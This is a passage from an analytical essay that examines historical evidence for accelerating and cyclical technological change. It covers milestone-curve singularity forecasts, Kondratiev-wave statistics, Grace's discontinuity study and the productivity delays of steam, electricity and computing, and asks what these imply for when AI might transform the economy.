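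These writers plot the wait after each milestone against the milestone's age. In Modis's list, the first stone tools appeared 2.2 million years ago, and the next milestone came 1.6 million years later. Farming began 11,000 years ago, and the next milestone (the wheel, writing and the first large civilisations) came about 6,100 years later. The list dates the industrial revolution to 225 years ago and the next milestone to 125 years after that.

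These numbers vary too widely for an ordinary graph, so both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line because the wait is always a sizeable fraction of the milestone's age. A milestone ten times older therefore has a wait roughly ten times longer.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, worked out where the line leads. He converted each wait into a rate by dividing one by it, so that a wait of 100 years becomes a hundredth of a milestone per year. Then he looked for the end date that gave the best fit. For Modis's list the formula is:

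rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

Under this formula, the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. In 1829, with 200 years left, the wait should have been about a century. As 2029 approaches, the waits shrink towards zero and the rate goes to infinity. Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with 1.9 in place of 2.054 and an end date of 2027.

Both curves account for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) shows that an exponential curve, the kind Kurzweil thought he had, accounts for only 28 percent in Modis's list.

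Korotayev says he at first seriously doubted how Modis and Panov had chosen, described and dated their milestones. The match between the lists changed his mind. Neither man knew of the other's work, and they shared no sources. Modis used only Western publications in English, while most of Panov's sources were by Russian scientists. Their lists are also very different, and only one milestone, the origin of life, has about the same name and date in both. Korotayev concludes that a simple law has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years.

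The disagreement between the lists seems to me a problem for that conclusion, though, rather than a point in its favour.

If Modis and Panov had both measured the same real sequence, they should have named mostly the same events. The milestones in their lists are spaced similarly, but between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten and Panov lists seven, and few of them correspond.

The near-perfect fit is also less impressive than it looks. The wait from one milestone to the next can't be longer than the first milestone's age, because the next one has already happened. On axes that run from decades to billions of years, this alone keeps the points near a line. The fit for Modis's list is 99.9 percent even though the waits vary from about a third to three-quarters of the time then left until 2029.

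### How a steady history can seem to accelerate

A common objection to these graphs is that people remember recent events in finer detail than old ones, which would produce the same line even if nothing had accelerated.

Suppose the people of an island make one invention every ten years for 20,480 years, for a total of 2,048 equally important inventions. A historian then writes a list of milestones. She knows the latest inventions individually but groups older ones into ages, with more inventions in each group the further back she goes. Each milestone on her list is twice as old as the next.

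| Milestone (years ago) | Wait until the next milestone (years) | Inventions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| 10,240 | 5,120 | 512 |
| 1,280 | 640 | 64 |
| 160 | 80 | 8 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |

The historian's points form an exact straight line on logarithmic axes. The rate of milestones is 2 divided by the number of years before the present, so invention seems about to become infinitely fast as she writes. A historian with the same habits 5,000 years earlier would have drawn the same line and expected invention to become infinitely fast in her own lifetime.

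The 2 in her formula comes from making each milestone twice as old as the next. If each were three times as old, the number would be 1.5. Likewise, spreading any 27 milestones evenly along a logarithmic axis from 10 billion years ago to the 1990s gives a number close to 2. Korotayev found similar numbers for Modis and Panov mostly because their lists are similar in length.

Modis groups separate events into single milestones. His milestone at 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion of animal life with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over about 200 million years. His milestone at 100 years ago combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, which appeared over a few decades.

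The island example shows that the line can appear without any acceleration, but real acceleration would produce it too. Lists compiled in different centuries could help separate the two explanations. If the line comes from memory, later lists should give later end dates. Modis and Panov worked within a few years of each other, so their similar end dates, 2027 and 2029, are consistent with both explanations.

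### Why the end date is fragile

The end date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, even when the list covers billions of years. Moving that date by 30 years changes the time between it and the start of farming by less than 0.3 percent, and the percentage is even smaller for older milestones.

The last gap in Modis's list is 45 years, from 1950 to 1995. If each later gap is half the one before, the later gaps add up to another 45 years and the series ends in 2040, about a decade from the date Korotayev got by fitting the whole list. Adding the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a milestone makes the last gap 27 years and, under the same halving assumption, moves the end date to 2049.

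The published dates vary as much as this suggests. Panov himself calculated 2004, not 2027, from his list, and in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from another list.

Counting from 1995, Korotayev's formula also implies milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the industrial revolution. All of them should already have happened. One could probably find an advance in AI for each of those years, but only by choosing events to fit the dates.

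Korotayev interprets the end date as a sign of an inflection point, around which acceleration gives way to slowing, rather than an explosion. His main reason is that world population began to fall below von Foerster's very similar curve in the early 1970s. Modis also expects change to slow after a peak around 2000. Kurzweil draws the opposite conclusion from the same milestones, and the list alone is not enough to determine who is right.

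### Silver's Technological Richter Scale

Silver's scale for ranking inventions has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a real acceleration. In the full set of levels, which Zvi quotes, level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 2 is a better way to brine a chicken that only one family knows. By level 4, somebody has paid for the invention. Post-it notes are at the bottom of level 6, and the video recorder is near the top of that level.

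| Level | Silver's description | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruptive effects throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, printing, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A technology that begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking humanity's dominant position |

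The scale is logarithmic, so each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below. Silver's rule that each level is also ten times rarer comes from earthquakes. Seismologists found the link between size and frequency by measuring shaking with instruments and counting the earthquakes of each size. No instrument measures the impact of an invention, and Silver stipulated his rule without counting the inventions at each level.

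In the middle of the scale, the rule is nearly true by definition. A level 6 invention is on the short list for technology of the year, a level 7 is one of the leading inventions of its decade, and a level 8 is a candidate for the best technology of its century. If inventors suddenly worked ten times as fast, each century would still have only a few candidates, but they would have to be better. The scale therefore cannot show whether large changes are becoming more common.

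Level 10 has nothing to count, because Silver's examples are AI taking control from humans and other forms of a technological singularity, none of which has happened. His nearest precedent is the rise of humans to dominance over roughly the last 12,000 years, which was not a single invention.

The placements are also open to argument. Silver put the blockchain at level 7 and the microwave oven at level 6. Zvi objected and polled his followers, comparing the blockchain with various level 6 inventions. The blockchain lost heavily, so he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He also doubts that AI could reach level 9 without reaching level 10 soon afterwards. If he is right, the tenfold rule would be badly misleading for AI, because AI would be nearly as likely to reach level 10 as level 9.

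### Sudden jumps in measured trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts used measurements, rather than judgements of importance, to search for abrupt jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of an Atlantic crossing. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier data as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years of progress at the old pace the record represented.

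Explosives are the simplest example. Over about a thousand years, their power relative to the same weight of TNT doubled twice, from about 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons had a relative power of about 4,500, a further eleven doublings that would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace.

Grace counts a jump as large if it represents more than a century of earlier progress, and as robust if it falls clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events passed both tests.

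| Event | Trend | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Tallest structure | From 13 to 62.5 metres |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | From over a week to hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | Far faster again |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | From about 1 mile to 25 |
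| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liners |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Far beyond the earlier trend |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | From about 2 to 4,500 times TNT |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, not 14 hours |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

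Few of these events changed how most people live. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Some jumps come from the choice of measure. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, barely faster than the record liners of 1909. Aeroplanes then improved steadily for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly far enough. When one made the crossing in 1919, the record jumped, reflecting all those years of improvement at once.

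Famous inventions, however, often produced no clear jump. Grace found no jump from penicillin in American syphilis deaths. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have produced a moderate one, but the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins seem to have produced larger ones. Printing's clearest effect on the number of books was to start a period of faster growth. An epochal change is much more like printing than like the Paris Gun, because its importance depends on how fast things improve afterwards and how much of life the improvement reaches.

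Jumps and faster growth tend to occur together. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in an important measure of AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward. The two AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, had no large jumps.

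The *Great Eastern* also shows the risk of extrapolating a curve to infinity. The size of British warships had been following roughly a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time by that curve, compared with about 400 years by the usual method. Then growth stopped, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

Most of the jumps came after 1800, which fits the acceleration in the lists of inventions, but Grace cautions that better records could explain this, because the researchers counted a jump only when they had enough data. There is no obvious increase within the well-recorded period. Seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900, including moderate ones, had happened by 1960. Nine is a small number, though, and the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. That selection also means their average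 of one large jump per trend every thousand years is probably too high for technology in general.

### What survives the compiler's choices

A list is most useful for conclusions that would still hold if someone else drew it up, such as the contrast between the centuries before and after 1700. Merging the entries on the list of 24 does not remove this contrast, and adding a few ancient devices would not either. Lost records must exaggerate the contrast, but they could explain all of it only if about two hundred ancient technologies as important as iron or printing were missing from the record.

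The modern gap is much less certain. It is 14 years if every twentieth-century entry on the list of 24 counts separately, 30 by DeLong's reckoning, and 50 after merging. A 50-year gap, which matches the one between Perez's revolutions, implies about a 40 percent chance of a new arrival within 25 years, while a 14-year gap implies an 83 percent chance. Both figures are for something on the scale of the aeroplane or the internet, not farming.

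A list would be more trustworthy if its compiler set the rule for including events before looking at the dates, and dated every technology at the same stage of its development. Economists have run into the same difficulty when using lists of "basic innovations" to test whether inventions come in waves.

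## Statistical tests for regular waves of innovation

A long wave, or Kondratiev wave, is a supposed cycle of about 40 to 60 years in prices, output or innovation. If innovation since the late 1700s has followed such a cycle, the date of the last wave gives a rough date for the next one, which a simple count of past changes can't do. Economists have argued about long waves for a century, and since the 1970s they have tested the idea on lists of "basic innovations", the first commercially successful versions of important new products and processes.

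### From price cycles to technological revolutions

The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev described the waves in the 1920s after studying prices, interest rates, trade and the output of coal and iron, mainly in Britain, France and the United States. *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) gives his dates for the upswings as about 1790 to the 1810s, the late 1840s to the early 1870s, and the early 1890s to around the First World War. A downswing followed each. Kondratiev thought the main cause was investment. He also noticed that inventors made unusually many important discoveries during downswings, which businesses usually applied widely only in the next upswing.

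In 1939, the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that innovation causes long economic waves. In his account, few people can put a radically new product or method into practice. Once one of them succeeds, many others imitate them, and credit and prices rise. Eventually prices and costs change so much that nobody can plan new ventures with confidence, so innovation pauses and the economy settles at a higher level. Schumpeter identified a wave of cotton, iron and steam from 1787 to 1842, a railway wave from 1842 to 1897, and a wave of electricity and cars after that.

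In *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, a review of Schumpeter's book, the economist Kuznets (1940) asked why a gifted entrepreneur would ever pause. If imitators take over as soon as an innovation succeeds, the pioneer is free to start on another industry, and innovations should arrive in a steady stream. Kuznets also pointed out that Kondratiev's evidence came mostly from prices and other amounts measured in money, which peaked around the Napoleonic Wars, the American Civil War and the First World War. Nobody had shown 50-year cycles in production volume or employment, or explained why inventions and wars, the supposed causes, should recur every 50 years.

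Kuznets thought Schumpeter's charts didn't show the waves Schumpeter saw in them. Schumpeter believed figures for pig iron consumption from about 1857 to 1913 showed the long wave very well. Kuznets saw no trace of it in the German and British lines, and he saw two cycles in the American line where Schumpeter's scheme required one.

In 1975, the German economist Gerhard Mensch argued that innovations cluster because firms neglect radical ideas while existing products make money, and take them up only when a depression leaves them no alternative. His list of basic innovations showed clusters in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete replied that he had relied on a source whose compilers never meant it as a representative sample. Their own evidence for clustering was weaker, and it pointed to clusters early in upswings.

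Carlota Perez's version of the wave theory is the one most often applied to AI. In her account, a technological revolution is a cluster of related technologies that changes the whole economy, but only after laws, firms and habits have adapted to it. According to her website, each resulting surge of development lasts about 50 to 60 years. She dates each revolution from a single event.

| Year | Starting event | Revolution |
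|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright opens a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford | The industrial revolution |
| 1829 | The *Rocket* locomotive passes its trials for the Liverpool to Manchester railway | Steam and railways |
| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie opens a steelworks near Pittsburgh | Steel and electricity |
| 1908 | Ford produces the first Model T | Oil, cars and mass production |
| 1971 | Intel announces its first microprocessor | Information and telecommunications |

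The gaps between Perez's revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. If revolutions started at random, four gaps would be this similar only about one time in fifty. But that calculation assumes that the dates were fixed before anyone looked for a pattern, and Perez chose the events herself, within a tradition that already expected half-century waves. For the same history, Schumpeter counted only three waves starting between 1771 and 1908, while Perez counts four revolutions.

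### What random innovation would look like

To test whether innovations cluster, statisticians compare them with a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a given average rate. Here are three imaginary centuries, each with 20 basic innovations.

| History | Innovations in each decade | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1, 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 3, 0, 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bunched without a rhythm | 3, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3, 1 | 2 | 5.2 |
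| Bunched every 50 years | 0, 0, 1, 6, 3, 0, 0, 1, 6, 3 | 2 | 5.2 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In a Poisson process it equals the mean, apart from sampling error, as in the top row. The decades still look uneven. With an average of two innovations per decade, about one decade in seven has none and about one in seven has four or more, so a historian could easily find a "cluster" that arose by chance.

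The counts in the lower two rows are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than a Poisson process would produce. Both rows contain the same ten numbers in different orders, so they are equally overdispersed, but only the bottom row would help predict the next burst. Overdispersion is therefore evidence that innovations bunch together, but not that the bunches follow a regular cycle.

A long-run increase in innovation also raises the variance, because later decades have higher counts than early ones, so any test for clusters has to allow for it. In the yearly counts that economists have used most, the fitted average rises from about 0.3 basic innovations a year in the 1760s to nearly three in the 1970s.

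### Tests on lists of innovations

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, built those yearly counts by merging two existing lists. They counted each innovation once and used the earlier date where the lists disagreed. They fitted a Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as random around an average that can change smoothly over time, and compared it with a model that allows extra random variation.

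The model with extra variation and a curved trend fitted better, so the clustering was real. But *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003) reports that no test found regular spacing or persistence, in which one busy period makes another more likely. The record resembles the middle row of the table. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that writers who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

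This counts more against Mensch than against Schumpeter. Silverberg points out that Schumpeter never said unrelated radical innovations would arrive together, since a single one could start a wave if it was radical enough. Schumpeter also denied that his theory implied waves of constant length. But this makes it unclear what evidence would have proved him wrong.

Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, made the opposing case. He conceded that Kuznets had been essentially right in 1940, but thought that better data had since answered the objection about bunching. He pooled three lists of innovations, giving more weight to those that appeared on more than one, and compared the average rates in periods when he expected fast innovation with those in periods when he expected slow innovation. The differences were statistically significant from the 1860s on. In one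 of the three lists, the average was 0.86 innovations a year in 1861–1881, 1.76 in 1881–1901, 0.81 in 1901–1927 and 1.44 in 1927–1962. He found only a steady increase before the mid-nineteenth century.

Silverberg objects that Kleinknecht's t-tests assume a normal distribution, which small yearly counts do not follow. He adds that dividing the record into periods chosen to match supposed waves can pick out stretches that were high or low by chance. The choice of periods clearly mattered, because when Solomos Solomou applied Mensch's narrower periods to another of the three lists, he found an almost perfectly random pattern.

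In 1987 Kleinknecht predicted that the 1960s and 1970s would turn out to have been poor decades for radical innovation, and that the 1980s and 1990s would bring a new surge. A measure that doesn't depend on anyone's list of great inventions gives this prediction some support.

Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy published this measure in 2021, in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*. They compared the wording of American patents since 1840, giving little weight to terms that were already common when an inventor filed. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. An early telephone patent, for instance, would use terms that were rare at the time but that many later inventors adopted. The highest-scoring patents count as breakthroughs, which are most common in the 1880s, the 1920s and 1930s, and from the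 1980s onward.

The two earlier peaks fall mostly within Kleinknecht's periods of fast innovation, and the third began when he said it would. This is probably the best evidence that bursts of innovation are more than an effect of how people compile lists of innovations. It is much weaker evidence that the bursts come at regular intervals, because three peaks give only two gaps. The measure also can't show whether a new burst has begun, because nobody can score a patent until later patents have been written.

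### Five cycles at once

de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, looked for a rhythm directly. They took Silverberg and Verspagen's counts for 1764 to 1976 and let the expected number of innovations in year t be

exp(a + bt + Σ[c sin(2πt/C) + d cos(2πt/C)])

The term bt allows for long-run growth. Each sine and cosine pair adds a regular cycle of C years, and c and d set its height and timing. De Groot and Franses tried 66 values of C one at a time, then combined those that fitted best in one model. They reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years.

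Only three of the five cycles pass the usual tests. A p-value is the chance that data without a cycle would appear to contain one at least as strong as the one found. It is 0.11 for the 13-year cycle and 0.34 for the 34-year cycle, so neither is convincing. The values for the 5-year and 24-year cycles, 0.008 and 0.005, look much better, but de Groot and Franses had already searched the same data for the cycle lengths that fit best. In a set of 66 unrelated tests, at least one would give a value below 0.01 by luck about half the time.

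The 61-year cycle has a p-value of 0.0001, which is too low for the search to explain. But the calculation assumes Poisson variation, and Silverberg and Verspagen had found that these counts vary more than that, so the true p-value is higher. They had also found that the long-run trend was curved, whereas de Groot and Franses allowed only a constant rate of growth. A 61-year cycle repeats only three and a half times in 213 years, so it may partly reflect the curve that their model left out.

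The relation between these cycles and the economy also reversed. Before 1850, innovation was low when the economic long wave was low, but between 1883 and 1970 innovation peaked around the times the wave was low, as Mensch's theory requires. De Groot and Franses say there is too little evidence to tell which pattern will hold in future.

### Waves in output and prices

If innovations drive long waves, the waves should also appear in output, where Kuznets had asked for evidence. Korotayev and Tsirel looked for them in world output growth from 1871 to 2007 using spectral analysis, which breaks a series into regular cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each explains.

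The full series showed a cycle of 52 to 53 years, but it explained only about 5 percent of the variation and was not statistically significant. Korotayev and Tsirel then replaced all the growth rates for 1914 to 1946 with an average, arguing that two world wars and the Great Depression had hidden the pattern. This lowered the cycle's p-value to between 0.06 and 0.07. Treating a 17-year cycle as part of the same wave lowered it further, to between 0.04 and 0.05, just inside the conventional 0.05 limit for significance.

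Those replacements cover almost a quarter of the record. Removing the effects of wars is reasonable if wars have nothing to do with long waves, but a theory of long waves ought to explain the Depression. The 17-year cycle is also doubtful. Kleinknecht suspected that cycles of about that length, which economists call Kuznets swings, result from using year-to-year changes, and growth rates are year-to-year changes.

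Korotayev and Tsirel could not find the wave in world output before 1870. If the wave were present, output should have grown faster in 1851–1875 than in 1876–1894, but it grew by 1.26 percent a year in the earlier period and 1.68 percent in the later one. They attribute this mainly to the collapse of China's economy during the Taiping Rebellion. Western output followed the expected pattern, growing by 2.45 percent a year and then 2.16 percent. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves even less world data for testing whether a cycle exists.

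Other researchers have had mixed results. In 1992, Rainer Metz reported long waves in European and world output, but Korotayev and Tsirel note that he later renounced the finding.

Spectral analysis assumes that each cycle keeps the same length throughout. Gallegati's *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* avoids this assumption by using wavelets, short bursts of oscillation that can fit each part of a series separately. He applied them to wholesale prices in France, Britain and the United States from 1791 to 2012, including the war years, and found five waves.

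The waves were irregular, however. British prices peaked in 1812, 1870, 1919, 1955 and 1989, so the gaps shrank from 58 years to 34. Gallegati also found four waves in world output since 1871, at dates close to those of Korotayev and Tsirel. But output turned before prices until the 1930s and after them from then on, which supports Kuznets's doubts about using prices as evidence of a wave in the whole economy.

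Gallegati's method also determines roughly how long the waves can be. It divides every series into bands according to how long the movements last, and he took the 32-to-64-year band as the long wave. Almost any long economic series has some movement in that band, so finding it is not in itself evidence of a cycle.

### How methods can create waves

An economist usually has to remove long-run growth before looking for a cycle, and this step can create one. Suppose a quantity grows faster and faster, and five readings taken 25 years apart are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The best-fitting straight line has the values −2, 2, 6, 10 and 14 at those dates. Subtracting it leaves 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, which looks like a wave a century long, although the original figures contain no wave.

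More flexible trends create shorter false waves. If someone fits a cubic curve by least squares, the data must cross the curve at least four times, whatever the data are, unless the fit is perfect. Four crossings divide a 140-year record into five stretches, alternately above and below the curve. If these are about equal, each lasts 28 years, and one high and one low stretch together make a wave of 56 years. Kondratiev often used cubic trends for his output series. He might well have found similar waves in data that had no cycle, though this doesn't prove that his waves were false.

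Kondratiev then smoothed the remainders by replacing each year's figure with a nine-year average, so one unusual year affected nine consecutive averages. Silverberg notes that repeated averaging can produce cycles of any length, an effect named after the statistician Eugen Slutsky.

Better methods can reduce these problems, but the record is still short. World output data since 1871 cover fewer than three long waves, and even price data since 1790 cover only about five. Kleinknecht, who believes long waves exist, accepts that too few have been recorded for any statistical test to prove that they recur regularly.

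Economic series also tend to contain swings of every length, and the slowest swings are usually the largest. In such data, the most prominent "cycle" is often about as long as the record allows. Silverberg suspects that the 50-year wave is an example, and that a longer record would show longer waves.

Even if long swings in output are real, they could occur without regular waves of innovation. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert built a model in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and each spreads gradually as firms invest in new equipment. Even without a built-in cycle, the simulated economy shows strong swings of 40 to 60 years.

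Perez can reply that most of these tests date innovations by their introduction, while she is interested in when whole systems of technology spread. Some evidence supports her. Silverberg describes studies of transport and energy which found that takeovers of old systems by new ones often lasted about 50 years and came about 50 years apart. He calls the reason a mystery. But there have been few such systems, and other technologies spread faster and at less regular intervals.

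### Whether AI begins a sixth wave

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, describes AI as a key development within the revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s and accelerated when the internet was privatized in the 1990s. The former IBM executive Wladawsky-Berger (2025) recalls asking her whether AI should count as a sixth revolution. She answered that it was better understood as a continuation of the existing one.

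Some people who use Perez's framework disagree. Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, a post in a personal newsletter, treats AI as the core of a new surge and says that Perez failed to anticipate this. Korotayev and Tsirel mention that wave theorists in the 2000s instead forecast a sixth wave based on nanotechnology and biotechnology.

Dates cannot settle this disagreement. Perez's past gaps of 33 to 63 years would put the next revolution anywhere between 2004 and 2034. That range fits both a sixth revolution that began with the chatbots of the early 2020s and one that hasn't started yet. AI's dependence on the chips and networks of the computing wave doesn't settle it either, because cars also depended on the steel of the wave before them.

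The chance of a new revolution soon depends on whether the waves come at regular intervals. Suppose Perez is right and no sixth revolution has begun by 2026, 55 years after the fifth began. If revolutions arrive at random, the long wait makes no difference, and the chance of a new one within 25 years is about 40 percent. If the gaps average 50 years and vary only as much as the four between her revolutions, the chance is over 90 percent. The tests give little reason to prefer the higher figure.

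The supposed cycles are also inconsistent with each other. The 61-year cycle in basic innovations peaked in 1819, 1880 and 1941, with low points in 1849, 1910 and 1971. Perez's revolutions of 1829 and 1875 began within ten years of a peak, but those of 1908 and 1971 began within two years of a low point. If the 61-year cycle continued, innovation would have peaked around 2002 and would reach its next low around 2032, which is about when Perez's intervals suggest a new revolution is due.

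## When steam, electricity and computing raised productivity

Tests for long waves mostly date an innovation by its first commercial use. People notice an epochal change later, when a technology alters how much they can produce or how they live. Economic historians have estimated when that happened for steam, electricity and computing, and found that the delays were long and unequal. The same records are the main evidence for the view that technology has transformed life only once, in the century after 1870.

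### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides growth in output among its sources. A technology contributes more if it makes up a larger share of the economy and if its own productivity is rising faster. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, does the sum for British railways between 1850 and 1870. Their output was worth 4.0 percent of the economy's, and their productivity rose by 3.5 percent a year:

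4.0% of the economy × 3.5% a year = 0.14 percentage points of growth a year

Investment adds a second part. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 percent a year, and railway profits were 2.1 percent of national income. Multiplying these gives another 0.12 points, for a total of 0.26. (Profits serve as the weight because, in a competitive economy, what capital earns should roughly match what it adds to output.)

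New technologies barely affect growth at first because they start as a small share of the economy. An industry that makes up a thousandth of the economy adds only 0.03 percentage points a year to growth, even if its productivity rises by 30 percent a year.

The method measures what a technology contributed, which is more than the growth a country would have lost without it, because investors would have put their money into something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore left out the investment part, which would cut the railways' 0.26 points to 0.14. The method also misses spillovers, the gains that other industries make by reorganising their work around a technology, unless someone estimates them separately. Spillovers account for most of electricity's effect on productivity.

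### Steam

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over half a century when James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Steam was slow to spread beyond the mines. In 1830 British steam engines supplied 165,000 horsepower, the same amount as waterwheels. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farms and most services used practically none.

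The main obstacle for steam power was cost. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. Progress then nearly stopped, and one horsepower cost a typical Manchester cotton mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines, which needed much better boilers, brought this down to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Crafts adds up the contributions of factory engines, railways and steamships to growth in British output per worker.

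| Period | Steam's contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) cites G. N. von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. Railways supplied most of the gain after 1830. The gains from steamships came later still, because early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 a steam voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was unprofitable, but by the 1890s steamships could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East.

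Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years. His totals leave out spillovers, but including them would probably not move the peak earlier, because inventors designed the famous eighteenth-century textile machines for other sources of power, and the most likely spillovers, such as larger factories and more specialised trade, came after 1850.

### Electricity

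Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan independently made usable light bulbs in the late 1870s. Edison's first power stations followed in the early 1880s, and the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* dates the first electric motors in factories to a year or two later. Yet in 1899, according to David (1990), only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took about two more decades to reach 50 percent.

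David's explanation starts with the layout of a steam-powered factory. One large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, and the machines stood where the shafts could reach them. An owner with a sound factory had little reason to scrap it. Many owners attached electric motors to the old shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. This saved some energy but not much else.

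The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the plant. Builders could put up cheaper single-storey factories with lighter walls, and a repair in one department no longer stopped the others. But most of these changes required a new factory, and American firms built many in the 1920s.

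David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped from 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 to 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Over the second decade, electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the decade before. Such a broad improvement suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions that happened to come at the same time.

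Rising wages were another common cause, alongside electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers good reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. Power also became cheaper as utilities joined into regional networks.

British and Japanese factories were also electrifying between the wars, and manufacturing productivity grew faster in both countries. Annual growth rose from 0.6 percent before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–1937 in Britain, and from 2.2 percent in 1908–1920 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s in Japan. This supports the electrical explanation, but the American increase was larger than either, so American conditions probably account for a good part of it. David and Wright also suspect that the war had delayed the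 redesign of American factories, which would have concentrated more of the gains in the 1920s.

Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points a year in the 1920s alone. Spillovers make up about 0.7 of the 0.98 points. He derives that figure from David and Wright's comparison across industries, which implies that individual motors added 2.4 points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing, and from manufacturing's share of the economy, which was roughly 30 percent. Without the spillovers, electricity's contribution in its best decade falls to about 0.3 points, less than steam's at its peak, so the ranking of the two technologies depends heavily on one statistical estimate.

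### Computing

The first electronic computers date from the 1940s and the microprocessor from 1971, but American productivity growth slowed after 1970. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 might well have said the same about dynamos, and that computers might take just as long to raise productivity.

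The boom came less than a decade after Solow's remark. Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, finds that American output per hour grew by 2.26 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, compared with an average of 1.38 percent across 1970–1994 and 2004–2015. In 1970 offices employed clerks to type and retype documents. By 2000 they had networked computers, and shops had barcode scanners. Gordon thinks most industries could make this change only once and had finished by about 2005. In the six years to 2015, output per hour grew by 0.5 percent a year.

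In Crafts's accounts, information and communications technology contributed 0.69 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to 1990, 0.79 from 1991 to 1995 and 1.86 from 1996 to 2000. So when Solow made his remark, computing was already adding more to annual growth than steam ever had. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon.

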